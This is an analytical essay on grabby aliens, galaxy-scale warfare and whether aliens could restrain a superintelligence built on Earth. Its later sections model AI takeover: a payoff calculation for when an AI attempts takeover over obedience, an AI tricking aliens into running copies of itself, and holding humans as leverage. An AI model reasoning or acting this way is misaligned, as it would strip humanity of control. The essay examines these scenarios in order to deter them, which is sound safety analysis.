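| Hanson and colleagues, one per million galaxies | 840,000 | 0.44 billion light years | 0.45 billion years |
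| Cook's best fit under self-indication | 7,000 | 2.2 billion light years | 2.3 billion years |
| Cook's example for decisions | 150 | 7.8 billion light years | 11 billion years |
| The limit at half light speed | 15 | 16.7 billion light years | Never |

Even in Cook's 7,000-civilisation world, light from a grabby civilisation has only about a one in 20 million chance of first reaching us in the next hundred years. If a superintelligence takes over the Earth this century, any aliens who could stop it would almost certainly have to be nearby and hidden already.

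Hanson and his co-authors in effect used the self-sampling assumption too, but found that aliens are common. Cook thinks they made a mistake. If there are many hard steps and some planets stay habitable for a very long time, almost all civilisations should arise on those planets, which would make us very unusual. The self-sampling assumption therefore favours few hard steps or short-lived planets. In either case, humans are not surprisingly early, so we don't need a deadline to explain when we appeared.

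Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replies that a deadline removes most of the problem, because aliens take the long-lived planets before life on them can use the extra time. He also objects to Cook's starting assumptions that planets probably stay habitable for at most about 10 billion years and that there are usually very few hard steps. An analysis that starts by assuming long-lived planets and many hard steps are unlikely cannot show much about whether the two are compatible.

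Cook answered that a deadline helps less than Hanson thinks. Suppose the universe became habitable at 5 billion years old and aliens fill it by 20 billion. A long-lived planet could still have 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, about three times as long as Earth had. With six hard steps, it would be 3⁶ = 729 times as likely to produce one, so Earth would still look unusual. An earlier deadline would weaken this objection, but would require aliens to be more common or to spread faster.

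Astronomers could help settle part of this dispute by finding out whether planets around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that last longest, can support advanced life. These planets orbit close to their stars, where flares may strip away their atmospheres. If they are habitable anyway, Cook thinks an expanding superintelligence from Earth would probably have aliens in its path, even under the self-sampling assumption.

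## When two expanding powers meet in space, can either push the other back?

In Olson's model, borders stay where they form because he assumes that nobody can take a settled galaxy from its owner. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge examined that assumption by analysing a hypothetical war between two civilisations that each fill a galaxy. He concluded that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would be very unlikely to wipe the defender out. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented the analysis to a wider audience in 2026.

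In Millidge's example, a power in the Andromeda galaxy attacks one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away. They have roughly equal resources, and both have invented everything worth inventing and prepared for war. Neither can travel faster than light or otherwise break the known laws of physics. Neighbouring galaxies give the attacker its best chance, because every difficulty of attacking grows with distance. Millidge mostly leaves out hacking, propaganda and diplomacy.

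### Lasers

The attacker could surround its stars with solar collectors, turn their output into laser light and aim it all at one spot. Because nothing outruns light, the defender would get no warning. Millidge supposes the beams carry 10³⁵ watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. At that power, delivering the roughly 10³² joules needed to blow the Earth apart would take about a thousandth of a second, not the ten microseconds Millidge gives or the "few microseconds" Wiblin gives. It would take about ten microseconds if the attacker used all the light of a large galaxy, roughly 10³⁷ watts.

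Millidge makes a larger mistake about focus. Every beam spreads as it travels, and the smallest spot it can make has a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL/D

Here λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. Millidge wants a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius and suggests arrays thousands of kilometres wide. But with a wavelength of one micrometre, a 300-kilometre spot needs an array 96 million kilometres wide, nearly two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An array that wide would still fit inside a swarm of collectors around a single star.

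Two critiques of such weapons err in the other direction. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, specifies an array at least a thousand times wider than the formula requires. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates that light from a one-kilometre laser would spread over about three light years on the way to the next galaxy, and concludes that lasers are ineffective at that distance. Its own formula gives a thousandth of that width, which makes the light a million times as intense. At the power the paper assumes, the beam would be hundreds of times as intense as the light at the Sun's surface.

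A laser can destroy a planet without being finely focused. An array 10,000 kilometres wide would make a spot 2.9 million kilometres in radius. About five millionths of the light would hit the Earth, but if the laser's total power were 10³⁵ watts, that would be enough to blow the planet apart in three and a half minutes.

A wide beam is also easier to aim. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. To hit the Earth with the 300-kilometre spot, the attacker would have to know the planet's average velocity over those five million years to within about 40 billionths of a metre per second. With the wide beam, the error could be a few hundred times larger.

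A target that moves at random is far harder to hit. Suppose a space habitat drifting between the stars changes its speed by 100 metres per second, in a direction the attacker cannot predict. The attacker must then spread its beam over everywhere the habitat might have gone. The table shows what happens if the attacker uses the Sun's whole output.

| Distance to the attacker | Age of the attacker's aim when the beam arrives | Radius of the region to cover | Intensity, compared with sunlight at Earth |
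|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 63 million km | 22 times |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 630 million km | 0.2 times |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 6.3 billion km | 0.002 times |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1.7 light years | Less than a billionth |

Even the full 10³⁵ watts from Andromeda would give the habitat only about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the attacker would have to repeat this for billions of habitats. From ten light years away, the power of a single star would be enough to burn the habitat. Sandberg likewise said in a 2023 interview with Wiblin that a swarm of lasers around a star could boil away planets many light years off but miss people in wandering spacecraft.

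A careful defender would therefore take its stars apart and divide the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Millidge, quoted by Wiblin, compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog." But the habitats would use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star, and a superintelligence spread across them would think more slowly because signals between its parts would have farther to travel.

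*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that the habitats would give off as much waste heat as a concentrated civilisation. The defender therefore cannot hide that it exists, but the attacker can see only where each habitat was 2.5 million years earlier, which is little help in aiming. The critique rightly rejects another of Millidge's ideas, sheltering behind a giant black hole. The hole's gravity bends light and concentrates it on the far side, so the shelter could be one of the most dangerous places to be.

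Giant black holes would also make poor weapons. Some shoot out jets of matter that stay narrow for thousands of light years, but *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that a jet with a one-degree spread would be about 44,000 light years wide by the time it reached the next galaxy. At that width, even a very powerful jet would be less than a ten-millionth as intense as sunlight at Earth. Turning the jet towards a new target could take millions of years.

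### Projectiles that can steer

To hit moving habitats, an attacker would need a weapon that can correct its course on the way. This could be a relativistic kill vehicle, a solid projectile fired at close to the speed of light. It carries no explosive, since its speed does all the damage, and it can survey the defender's galaxy as it approaches and pick a target.

A projectile travels slower than light, so a defender that sees the launch has time to prepare. Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000 years as the most warning possible at 90 per cent of light speed, but it is nearer 280,000. Faster projectiles cut the warning much more than they raise the cost:

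| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of each kilogram, in megatons of TNT | Most warning possible from Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 28 | 280,000 years |
| 99% | 131 | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 459 | 2,500 years |

A projectile at 99.9 per cent of light speed takes about 16 times as much energy to launch as one at 90 per cent, and gives the defender a hundredth of the warning time. But the gas inside a galaxy would severely heat a projectile moving that fast, and a defender could scatter dust along its likely routes.

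The defender can deflect the projectile without destroying it, by firing lasers that burn material off one side. This blinds the projectile's sensors and pushes it off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, a thousand years before impact, makes the projectile miss by 32 million kilometres, unless it has enough fuel left to steer back.

*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* argues that deflecting a projectile takes more energy than Millidge claims. In its example, a million-tonne projectile is one light hour away, travelling at 90 per cent of light speed, and the defender must push it 100 kilometres aside. The paper allows about 4,000 seconds for this and estimates the energy needed at 10²⁰ joules. But a projectile this fast follows closely behind its own light, so a defender that first sees it at one light hour has only about 400 seconds until it hits, and the defender's laser would need almost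 half of that to reach it. The push would therefore have to be about twenty times as strong, which would take some 2 × 10²¹ joules.

But the attacker used more than 10²⁶ joules just to bring the projectile up to speed, about 60,000 times the energy the defender used to push it aside. If that ratio held throughout a war, one galaxy could hold off a power that commanded tens of thousands of galaxies. The ratio probably would not hold, because the attacker could send decoys or break each projectile into a million pieces near the target. Pushing all the pieces aside takes no more energy than pushing aside the whole projectile, but the defender has to find and track every piece.

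### Invaders

An attacker that wants to own a galaxy eventually has to land machines there, and they have to slow down first. A braking rocket points its exhaust at the defender, who can then see it coming, possibly for thousands of years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for settling other galaxies, a fusion probe that arrives at 80 per cent of light speed needs 15 tonnes of rocket to deliver a 30-gram replicator. Wiblin's estimate that the equipment for slowing down weighs about as much as everything else is therefore far too low for a rocket. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without fuel, but it would give off radiation that the defender could see.

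Surviving invaders would face an opponent with its industry all around it, while their own supplies would be millions of years away. Millidge therefore expects invaders to matter only late in a war, after lasers and projectiles have worn down the defences.

Very small invaders are more worrying. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, 14 seconds of the Sun's output would launch a million fusion probes. If the defender destroyed 99.999 per cent of them, about ten would still get through, and one might be enough to build an army from local material. A defender therefore can't rely on its outer defences alone. It also has to watch everything inside its galaxy, even while the attacker bombards its sensors. But the defender already owns the material a replicator would need, so the intruder would have to steal it to grow.

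Attacking with a message would take fewer resources than attacking with a probe. In the interview, Sandberg says that the more an attacker knows about its enemy, the less force it needs. An attacker that knows exactly what the enemy believes can win it over with a letter, one that knows a little less can shoot it, and one that knows only roughly where it is has to blow up the whole area. He thinks computer viruses and clever ideas might be the most dangerous weapons of all. Millidge expects mature AIs to be able to protect themselves against hacking, and Hanson also guesses that advanced civilisations would be fairly immune to hostile messages. Neither has shown this, and a single flaw copied into every habitat could undo the advantages of distance.

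### Reasons for a border to stay where it is

Sandberg argues in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* that neighbours in space might not fight, partly because their borders would be nearly flat and their technology nearly equal. If two civilisations set out at about the same time, neither bulges into the other's territory, so neither can attack a border galaxy from several sides at once. By the time they meet, after hundreds of millions of years, both have probably reached the limits of what technology allows.

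Another is the scorched earth threat from Sandberg's model of the race to the stars, in which a losing defender destroys its own resources, perhaps by dumping its hydrogen into black holes. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1, an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of taking it, and the defender can destroy 90 per cent of its value first. The attacker can then expect to gain only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so it should attack only if the war uses up resources worth less than 8 per cent of an intact galaxy.

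The threat works best if the defender would carry it out. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips loses nothing by burning a galaxy that it can no longer turn into paperclips. One that cares about living things might prefer to let aliens have the galaxy, if they would put it to decent use. That would make it easier to rob, unless it had committed in advance to destroying everything.

Sandberg argues that threats of mutual destruction fail at large enough scales. An attacker spread over a million galaxies could lose hundreds of them to retaliation with little effect on the whole, and it would not learn of the losses for millions of years. A defender can make conquest unprofitable, but it can't threaten its neighbour's existence.

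Wiblin adds that a war between galaxies would be visible across much of the universe, so other civilisations might intervene. That might worry an attacker with long-term plans, but it would not save the victim, since help from 100 million light years away would arrive at least 200 million years after the war began. He also thinks a power with a specific complaint about its neighbour could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

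If defence is this strong, whoever settles a galaxy first usually keeps it, and a superintelligence that wanted as many paperclips as possible would make more by staying at home than by invading. Wiblin concludes that a land grab lasting a few million years will decide almost permanently who owns what. A few million years is long enough to reach the nearest galaxies, but reaching the distant ones takes billions.

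### When the defender is not ready

Millidge assumes that the two sides are equal and finds that neither can win. His conclusion is much weaker if they differ in resources, technology or readiness, as real opponents may. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* calls his argument circular because of this assumption, but that goes too far, since he calculates what each move requires and could in principle have found that the attacker wins.

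A young civilisation is the clearest example of a power that is vulnerable to attack. Humans live on one planet, whose path a distant observer can predict, and a first swarm of collectors around the Sun would be just as easy to hit. Wiblin considers an attack in the next thousand years very unlikely, because none has succeeded in the last billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if aliens had destroyed the Earth, no humans would be here to notice. People would therefore find no past attack even in a fairly dangerous universe. Sandberg describes the same bias for asteroid impacts. An early superintelligence from Earth would also be vulnerable until it had spread out, and Wiblin thinks it could spread around the solar system within a thousand years.

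Frontier settlements are also young. A billion-year-old civilisation may have been in a border galaxy for only a few thousand years, with few habitats and no ring of sensors there. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two powers reach at about the same time. Once one side has filled the galaxy, the other would face a prepared defender.

The assumption of equal technology depends on technology having a limit. If it does, a head start of a hundred million years makes no difference to the quality of weapons. If research keeps discovering new physics, the older side might have weapons that the younger one cannot detect, and the younger side would learn little about its chances from Millidge's comparison of lasers and projectiles.

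Distance protects less inside a galaxy than between galaxies. Sandberg expects the advantage to shift back and forth between attack and defence as the scale grows. Weapons are dangerous in Earth orbit, where everything is close together, but someone on Mars has months to dodge a missile. Better engines might make whole solar systems easy to attack, but galaxies are so large that war becomes slow again. Two superintelligences from Earth that each settled half the stars of the Milky Way would therefore be much less secure than two that had settled different galaxies.

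### Attackers who do not want the resources

A defender can make conquest use up more resources than it gains, but this deters only attackers that want resources. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that wants above all to reduce suffering and believes that its neighbour causes a great deal of it. Such an attacker might keep up a bombardment for as long as it had energy to spare. The defender could not deter it by burning its own galaxy, because that would serve the attacker's aim. A dispersed defender would probably survive, but it could never again gather its computers in one place.

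Vacuum decay would be worse, if physics allows it. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, something might push a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread outwards at almost the speed of light, destroying all ordinary matter in its path. Nobody could see it coming, stop it or dodge it. Physicists do not know whether anyone could trigger it deliberately.

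In his interview with Wiblin, Sandberg calls this "only a local problem", because the expansion of space would carry distant galaxies away before the bubble reached them. But a bubble that started on Earth today could still eventually destroy the entire reachable universe.

An attacker gains no territory this way and also destroys its own home. So only agents that prefer an empty universe to one in which their rivals flourish would have a reason to do it. A less extreme agent might still threaten to do it, and no number of mobile habitats would protect the victim.

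### Hanson's nightmare

Hanson's *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022, reprinted in *Our Future*) describes how even mature, evenly matched civilisations that want to keep what they have might waste most of it on defence. Hanson agrees with Millidge that long-range beams would miss important targets, because civilisations would keep the targets' locations unpredictable. The side with more forces nearby would therefore win battles. A civilisation that expected trouble at its border would tax its interior and ship resources to the border over millions of years. If its neighbour did not do the same, the better-armed civilisation could eventually advance with overwhelming force, and the weaker one might flee or surrender without a fight.

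Hanson says this requires five things:

- The civilisations plan for the very distant future.
- They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but cannot easily turn them back to peaceful use.
- Defence has only a modest advantage over attack.
- Governments are strong enough to tax the interior for the sake of the border.
- They are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when it is outnumbered.

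Each civilisation would have to decide how much to arm long before it knew anything about its neighbours. If all of them prepared for the worst, they might waste most of the resources in the universe on armies that never fought.

Such armies would be hard to move at high speed. Settlers can travel fast because a tiny seed grows into a civilisation on arrival, but an army has to bring its full weight. Launching a tonne of equipment at half the speed of light takes the energy from fusing about 22 tonnes of hydrogen. At 2 per cent of light speed, it takes about 29 kilograms. Hanson suggests that 2 per cent might be fast enough to overrun a neighbour completely in the hundred billion years or so before the expansion of the universe cuts galaxy clusters off from one another.

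That overstates the attacker's reach. An army moving at 2 per cent of light speed could never cover more than about 330 million light years, in present-day distances, because space is expanding. With one expanding civilisation per million galaxies, as in Hanson's model, a typical territory is about a billion light years across. The army could advance perhaps a third of the way through it, and the neighbour would suffer a terrible loss but survive. To cross all of it, the army would need to travel at about 6 per cent of light speed, which takes about nine times as much energy.

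Alliances could also upset a stable border. Where three civilisations meet, two can combine against the third. As they advance, their borders start to bend around its territory. The third civilisation would then lose the protection of flat borders, and each ally would gain a further advantage. Hanson expects civilisations to try to seem alike, so that others will choose them as allies.

How much a civilisation wastes on conflict depends on the offence-defence balance. Suppose that two neighbours have equal resources and that attack takes k times as many resources as defence. A civilisation is then safe, even if its neighbour puts everything into attack, as long as it uses 1/k of its own resources for defence, which is 1 per cent if k is 100 and half if k is 2.

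As the balance shifts from defence towards attack, the harm may rise and then fall. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. They do worst in between, where they need huge arsenals to deter each other. Hanson's nightmare belongs in this middle range. If deflecting a projectile really takes tens of thousands of times fewer resources than launching it, two galaxies would fall well outside that range, though two neighbouring stars might not.

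### Would settling space lead to war?

The philosopher Émile Torres goes further than Hanson and argues that spreading into space is itself a mistake, because it invites catastrophic war. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out the argument. Thomas Hobbes held that people without a common government fight for gain, out of fear and for reputation, and that only a power above them all can stop the cycle. Torres thinks no such power could govern space, for three reasons:

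- Settlers would evolve or redesign themselves until the colonies no longer understood one another.
- Messages would take too long for shared institutions to work.
- Weapons would be too destructive and too varied for deterrence to hold.

States on Earth have no world government either, and they are often at peace. Political scientists have suggested that democracies rarely fight each other and that trade discourages war. Torres replies that colonies might not be democracies and might have nothing to trade. Sandberg partly agrees about trade, arguing that shipping raw materials over such distances would cost more than the materials were worth, so civilisations could exchange little except information and services.

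Danaher replies that distance should make war less likely. Hobbes's cycle begins when people want the same scarce things and can see someone who might take them. Colonies that share no resources and rarely hear from each other have less to fight about than people crowded together on one planet. He also points out that Torres shows only that nobody could rule out a war, and people sensibly do many things despite dangers they can't rule out.

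Torres and Danaher may both be right, but at different distances. Torres's weapons would be most dangerous between neighbouring stars, where targeting information is only a few years old, while the isolation Danaher describes is most nearly complete between galaxies. Superintelligences might also avoid the first of Torres's problems, since a machine can check each copy for errors and reaching the farthest galaxy takes only a few rounds of copying.

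### Bargaining by slow post

Two AIs on Earth might avoid war by inspecting each other and making binding deals, but signal delays make this much harder in space. In Hanson's model, two civilisations that share a border typically originate about a billion light years apart, so sending a question from one home system to the other and getting an answer would take at least two billion years.

The settlers on either side of the border would be close enough to talk, but they could not ask home for instructions, so they would have to make the deals themselves. Settlers on different stretches of the border might agree to different terms, and each group would learn of the others' promises only long afterwards. Sandberg warns in the interview that one side of such a civilisation could not tell the other about its deals with aliens for a billion years, and that the negotiations might be very inconsistent.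 A civilisation could reduce the problem by giving every probe the same negotiating rules before launch, though its neighbours could then learn the rules at one border and exploit them at another.

Checking a promise is also easier near the border. A settlement could open its computers to its neighbours and prove that it planned no attack. But it couldn't prove that the galaxies a hundred million light years behind it still ran the same program, because their light would show only what they had been doing a hundred million years before.

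Slow armies are an exception. If a civilisation began moving forces towards the border from a million light years away at 2 per cent of light speed, the forces would take 50 million years to arrive. Its neighbour could see them leave after one million years and would have 49 million to respond. Two civilisations could therefore agree not to mass forces at the border and have a good chance of catching a cheat in time. They could do much less about lasers, which give no warning and may look just like equipment for sending power between stars.

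In another essay in *Our Future*, Hanson suggests that civilisations that never expand could mediate between two expanding powers. Before they meet, both powers may have received messages from dozens of the same quiet civilisations. Those messages could propose a dividing line, and each power would know that the other had seen it too.

### What a strong defence protects

A strong defence protects whoever holds a galaxy, whatever they want to do with it. An alien civilisation that had prepared in time could stop a misaligned superintelligence from Earth at their common border, and a superintelligence aligned with humanity could likewise stop a hostile alien one. But neither defender could do much about the galaxies beyond that border.

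Suppose aliens who cared about humans met such a superintelligence half a billion years from now and found it holding people, or copies of their minds, somewhere in its territory. A rescue would take as many resources as a conquest, and the bombardment needed to break the defences would also hit the prisoners. The superintelligence could also threaten to kill them. The aliens might do better to trade for the prisoners, but raw materials are not worth shipping, so they could offer only information or a promise about how they would use their own galaxies.

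## Could aliens restrain a superintelligence before ever meeting it?

Aliens who arrived half a billion years from now would be too late to protect anyone on Earth. Before then, aliens could restrain a superintelligence built on Earth only if they were already near the Sun, or if it held back because it thought they might be.

### Watchers near the Sun

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, Vinding (2023) disputes the usual reasons for being more than 99.99 per cent sure that no advanced aliens are nearby. He argues that if such aliens kept quiet, the world might look much as it does now.

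Vinding, in *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, imagines AIs from Earth one day sending hidden probes to study life around other stars, partly to learn what rivals they might eventually meet. He guesses that something like this is 1 to 10 per cent likely. But if one civilisation's probes find a thousand others at roughly our stage, 1,000 of the 1,001 civilisations are being watched, so a civilisation that didn't know which it was should expect to be watched. Even if the probes find only two others, the chance of being watched is two in three.

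If being watched is a thousand times as likely as watching, a 1 per cent chance that Earth's descendants will do the watching implies a 1,000 per cent chance that Earth is being watched, which is impossible. Without evidence that Earth came first, 1 per cent is therefore too high. So the comparison may be a reason to doubt that hidden probes ever become common, rather than a reason to think they are here.

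Several older ideas also have aliens hiding or keeping their distance:

| Idea | What people on Earth should see | Why act while a rival has only one planet |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent rulers:** an old civilisation controls the region but leaves it looking natural | An empty-looking sky, perhaps with rare, puzzling sightings | The rival's technology could eventually equal theirs |
| **Zoo hypothesis:** aliens watch young civilisations and avoid contact | An empty-looking sky, as long as every group of aliens obeys the rule | The rival could disturb the other planets they are watching |
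| **Hidden expansion:** an advancing civilisation conceals itself until it has surrounded its neighbours | Nothing, until it is too late to flee | The rival could escape and return stronger |
| **Dark forest:** civilisations hide, and destroy any others they find | Silence | The rival could strike first |

Vinding thinks technology probably has limits. A young civilisation that reached them could have machines as good as those of a civilisation a billion years older. If defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking it, the older civilisation would do best to act before the younger one had spread. Vinding expects the older civilisation to study the younger one more closely as it nears those limits, and then perhaps to halt its development permanently.

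The watchers would have to be very close if they waited for a clear sign of a superintelligence on Earth. Suppose five years pass between that sign and the superintelligence's first launch. The news has to reach the watchers and their response has to come back, so they must be within two and a half light years. The nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away, so they would need machines inside the solar system that could act without waiting for instructions from home. If they instead took the radio broadcasts of about ninety years ago as their warning, they could be up to 45 light years away.

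One objection to the idea of silent rulers is that a single disobedient faction could start building visible structures around stars. A large majority might be able to stop that faction, and if the first civilisation in a region chose silence, it could impose that choice on all later ones. Staying silent would also limit how much energy a civilisation could use, since collectors that captured most of a star's light would give off waste heat that others could see.

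The self-indication assumption favours theories with more observers like us. It therefore favours silent rulers over grabby civilisations, because silent rulers let new civilisations arise in their territory. Silent rulers might also explain why so few civilisations expand in the world that best fits Cook's version of the assumption. Both points support silent rulers only to the extent that the assumption is sound.

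People would have less protection under the zoo hypothesis. Aliens who want to see how civilisations develop undisturbed might regard an AI replacing its makers as part of that development. They might step in only when the AI tried to leave. If they had millions of inhabited planets to watch, they might also guard each one loosely.

### Hiding the advance

In *Hidden universal expansion*, Armstrong suggests that an expanding civilisation might hide only for a while. Light from its engineering would normally reach Earth before its machines did. With a hundred years' warning, people might rush to build advanced AI, surround the Sun with collectors and launch escape ships. The civilisation might never catch the fugitives, who could develop weapons to use against it over billions of years. It would therefore delay its visible engineering by years or decades, until its neighbours could no longer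 escape.

Suppose a civilisation started expanding T years ago at speed v. Its light has filled a sphere of radius cT, and its machines a smaller sphere of radius vT. The share of the larger sphere that the machines have not reached is

1 − (v/c)³

This is 27 per cent if they travel at 90 per cent of light speed, and 3 per cent at 99 per cent. Armstrong accepts that his idea explains our empty sky only if we are in this outer shell. One reader asked why the newcomers would not fire self-copying machines at every planet. Armstrong replied that nuclear weapons used in the resulting fight might alert the next civilisation along.

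Aliens who expanded undetected could trap a superintelligence from Earth before it knew it had a rival. But they would have to arrive in the short period between its creation and its first launches, which would be a remarkable coincidence after billions of years. Aliens who had arrived long ago and ruled silently since then would not depend on this coincidence.

### The dark forest

The name "dark forest" comes from a novel by Liu Cixin, in which every civilisation is like a hunter creeping between the trees. The physicist Adrian Kent had suggested a similar idea earlier. *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011) proposes that life may have arisen in many places, but that selection on a cosmic scale tends to wipe out species that advertise themselves.

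The economist Wim Naudé applies the idea to AI in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be artificial and may be dangerous even if humans solve alignment on Earth. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one might suddenly become strong. In his simplest game, Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a nearby civilisation that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. Earth gets −1 if the other side strikes and 0 otherwise. The other side gains only by striking, because that removes a future threat. It will therefore strike if Earth broadcasts, so Earth's best choice is to stay silent.

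The result follows from these payoffs, which include no benefit from friendly contact and no penalty for striking. Suppose instead that a stranger has a 5 per cent chance of one day destroying the civilisation that found it, but that striking first has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the attacker to someone who will destroy it. The attacker is then safer doing nothing. Naudé himself notes that a civilisation would hesitate to strike if this gave away its position. Earth's atmosphere has also shown chemical signs of life that distant observers could detect for hundreds of millions of years.

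Naudé draws the surprising conclusion that humanity should speed up AI development, because it may need AI to detect aliens and defend itself. The timescales do not support this. He cites an estimate that we might meet expanding aliens in about 500 million years, and a ten-year delay to make AI safer would hardly affect our readiness for that. If hostile aliens are already nearby and millions of years ahead, ten years of faster research would hardly narrow the gap. He also recommends expanding into the galaxy while avoiding the appearance of a rapidly expanding civilisation, which would be difficult.

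He adds that the whole argument may reflect human bias. AIs did not evolve by competing for food and territory, and they might prefer to cooperate with one another or keep apart.

### Why has nobody intervened?

No alien watchers have visibly intervened on Earth, despite world wars and nuclear weapons. How strongly this counts against their being here depends on when they would act. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that watchers are here. If half of all possible watchers would have stepped in by now, the lack of intervention cuts that chance to about 0.5 per cent. If nine in ten would wait until a superintelligence was about to leave the planet, the chance falls only to about 0.9 per cent.

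The past is therefore good evidence against aliens who want to prevent human suffering, but weak evidence against aliens who only want to prevent a rival. Vinding acknowledges that aliens who watch and let even terrible suffering continue would be bad news. The selection effect that weakens Wiblin's argument about past attacks also applies here, at least to interventions that would have left no humans alive.

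We see no sign of dangerous superintelligences elsewhere in the galaxy. This could be because they often arise but something restrains them before they fill it. It could also be because they never arise, which requires fewer assumptions.

### Broadcasting a warning

A superintelligence that was unsure whether aliens were watching might behave as though they were, even if none exist. One proposal is to make it less sure that it is unwatched by radioing a warning to other stars or galaxies while people still control the transmitters. The message would warn that a dangerous AI might soon control the Earth, and that nobody should run code or build machines from later signals. It would also ask aliens to treat any AI from Earth according to how it had treated its makers.

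This is supposed to help in two ways. An AI might plan to spread at the speed of light by tricking aliens into running a copy of it, so warning them would reduce what it could gain from a takeover. The request for reciprocity would also give the AI a reason to spare people.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued obedience at 20 and a failed takeover at 0. Without aliens, it will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If it has a 21 per cent chance of beating humanity, by its own estimate, a 5 per cent risk that aliens would then defeat it is enough to deter it. If it puts that chance at 90 per cent, the risk from aliens must be at least 78 per cent. The possibility of aliens would therefore mainly deter an AI that was already close to holding back.

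It should be much easier to influence how an AI treats people after it has won. The Sun is one of about 10²² stars within reach, so the AI would give up almost nothing by leaving people the Earth. Even a tiny chance of punishment might outweigh that loss. The chance would have to be higher if the AI feared that people would build a rival. If sparing them carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the AI would be deterred from killing them only if it saw a greater than one-in-a-million chance that aliens would punish it just as severely.

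The warning adds little to this chance. Aliens close enough to intervene soon would probably know about the Earth already, while those in the Andromeda galaxy would not receive the message for 2.5 million years. Signal strength seems a smaller problem, although critics doubt that a signal could be read at such distances. In Andromeda, a dish roughly 400 kilometres wide could pick up a signal as strong as the one the Arecibo radio telescope sent in 1974, and an advanced civilisation could presumably build such a dish.

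Supporters answer that the message is meant mainly for the AI. If someone shouts out of a window that there is an intruder in the room, neither they nor the intruder knows whether a police officer is outside. Choosing a distant target would prolong the uncertainty, because no answer could arrive from Andromeda for five million years.

But a superintelligence would be much better than people at judging whether aliens might be nearby. It could build better telescopes, search the solar system for probes and calculate how far the message would carry. The message would not deter it if it concluded that nobody was near, and if it concluded that somebody probably was, it would have reason for caution anyway. The message might have more effect on an earlier, less capable AI, especially if developers trained that AI on text that discussed the plan.

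The AI would not have to wait for an answer before taking over, either. It could expand immediately and keep a few people alive, or store records detailed enough to recreate them, in case aliens arrived later. The broadcast could also do harm, because if people went on to build an aligned AI, aliens who had heeded the warning would distrust everything that AI sent them.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

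A superintelligence might also show restraint out of respect for powers it never expects to meet. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, calls these powers the cosmic host: whatever beings have preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. The host might include alien superintelligences, gods or the operators of a simulation in which we live. His argument has four steps:

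1. A host probably exists. The universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, or there may be many universes. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it.
2. Its members may share norms. They might develop similar values as they mature, make agreements where they can meet, or predict one another's choices where they cannot.
3. A new superintelligence has reason to follow these norms. It may meet members of the host later, and others may reward or punish it according to how they predict it will act. It may also have a moral reason, as a train passenger may have reason to leave the window open because everyone else in the compartment wants it open.
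4. People therefore have reason to build a superintelligence that will be a good "cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands.

Bostrom allows that parts of the universe may be out of the host's reach, and that a simulator may have chosen not to interfere. The host might even want humans to build a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be better than humans at working out the norms and acting on them. He tentatively concludes that the host might welcome a delay that improved the superintelligence's character, but would dislike one that made it much more likely that no superintelligence was ever built.

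A superintelligence that was easily satisfied would find these norms easier to follow. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might value the two equally, and would have more to gain by defying its neighbours.

### Cooperating without contact

Civilisations that can never communicate could share norms only through acausal coordination, in which each chooses partly by reasoning about how the others choose. One version, evidential cooperation in large worlds, assumes that a big enough universe probably contains distant agents who reason much as you do.

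Suppose A and B are AIs in regions that will never exchange a signal. Each can create 3 units of what the other wants by giving up 1 unit of what it wants itself. A thinks B reasons in a similar way, so it puts the chance that B helps at 70 per cent if A decides to help and 20 per cent if A refuses.

| A's choice | What A gives up | What A expects from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 1.1 |
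| Refuse | 0 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents, A should help. A should refuse under causal decision theory, because A can't affect B and is 1 unit better off refusing whatever B does. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours helping whenever A's choice shifts the probability that B helps by more than 1/3.

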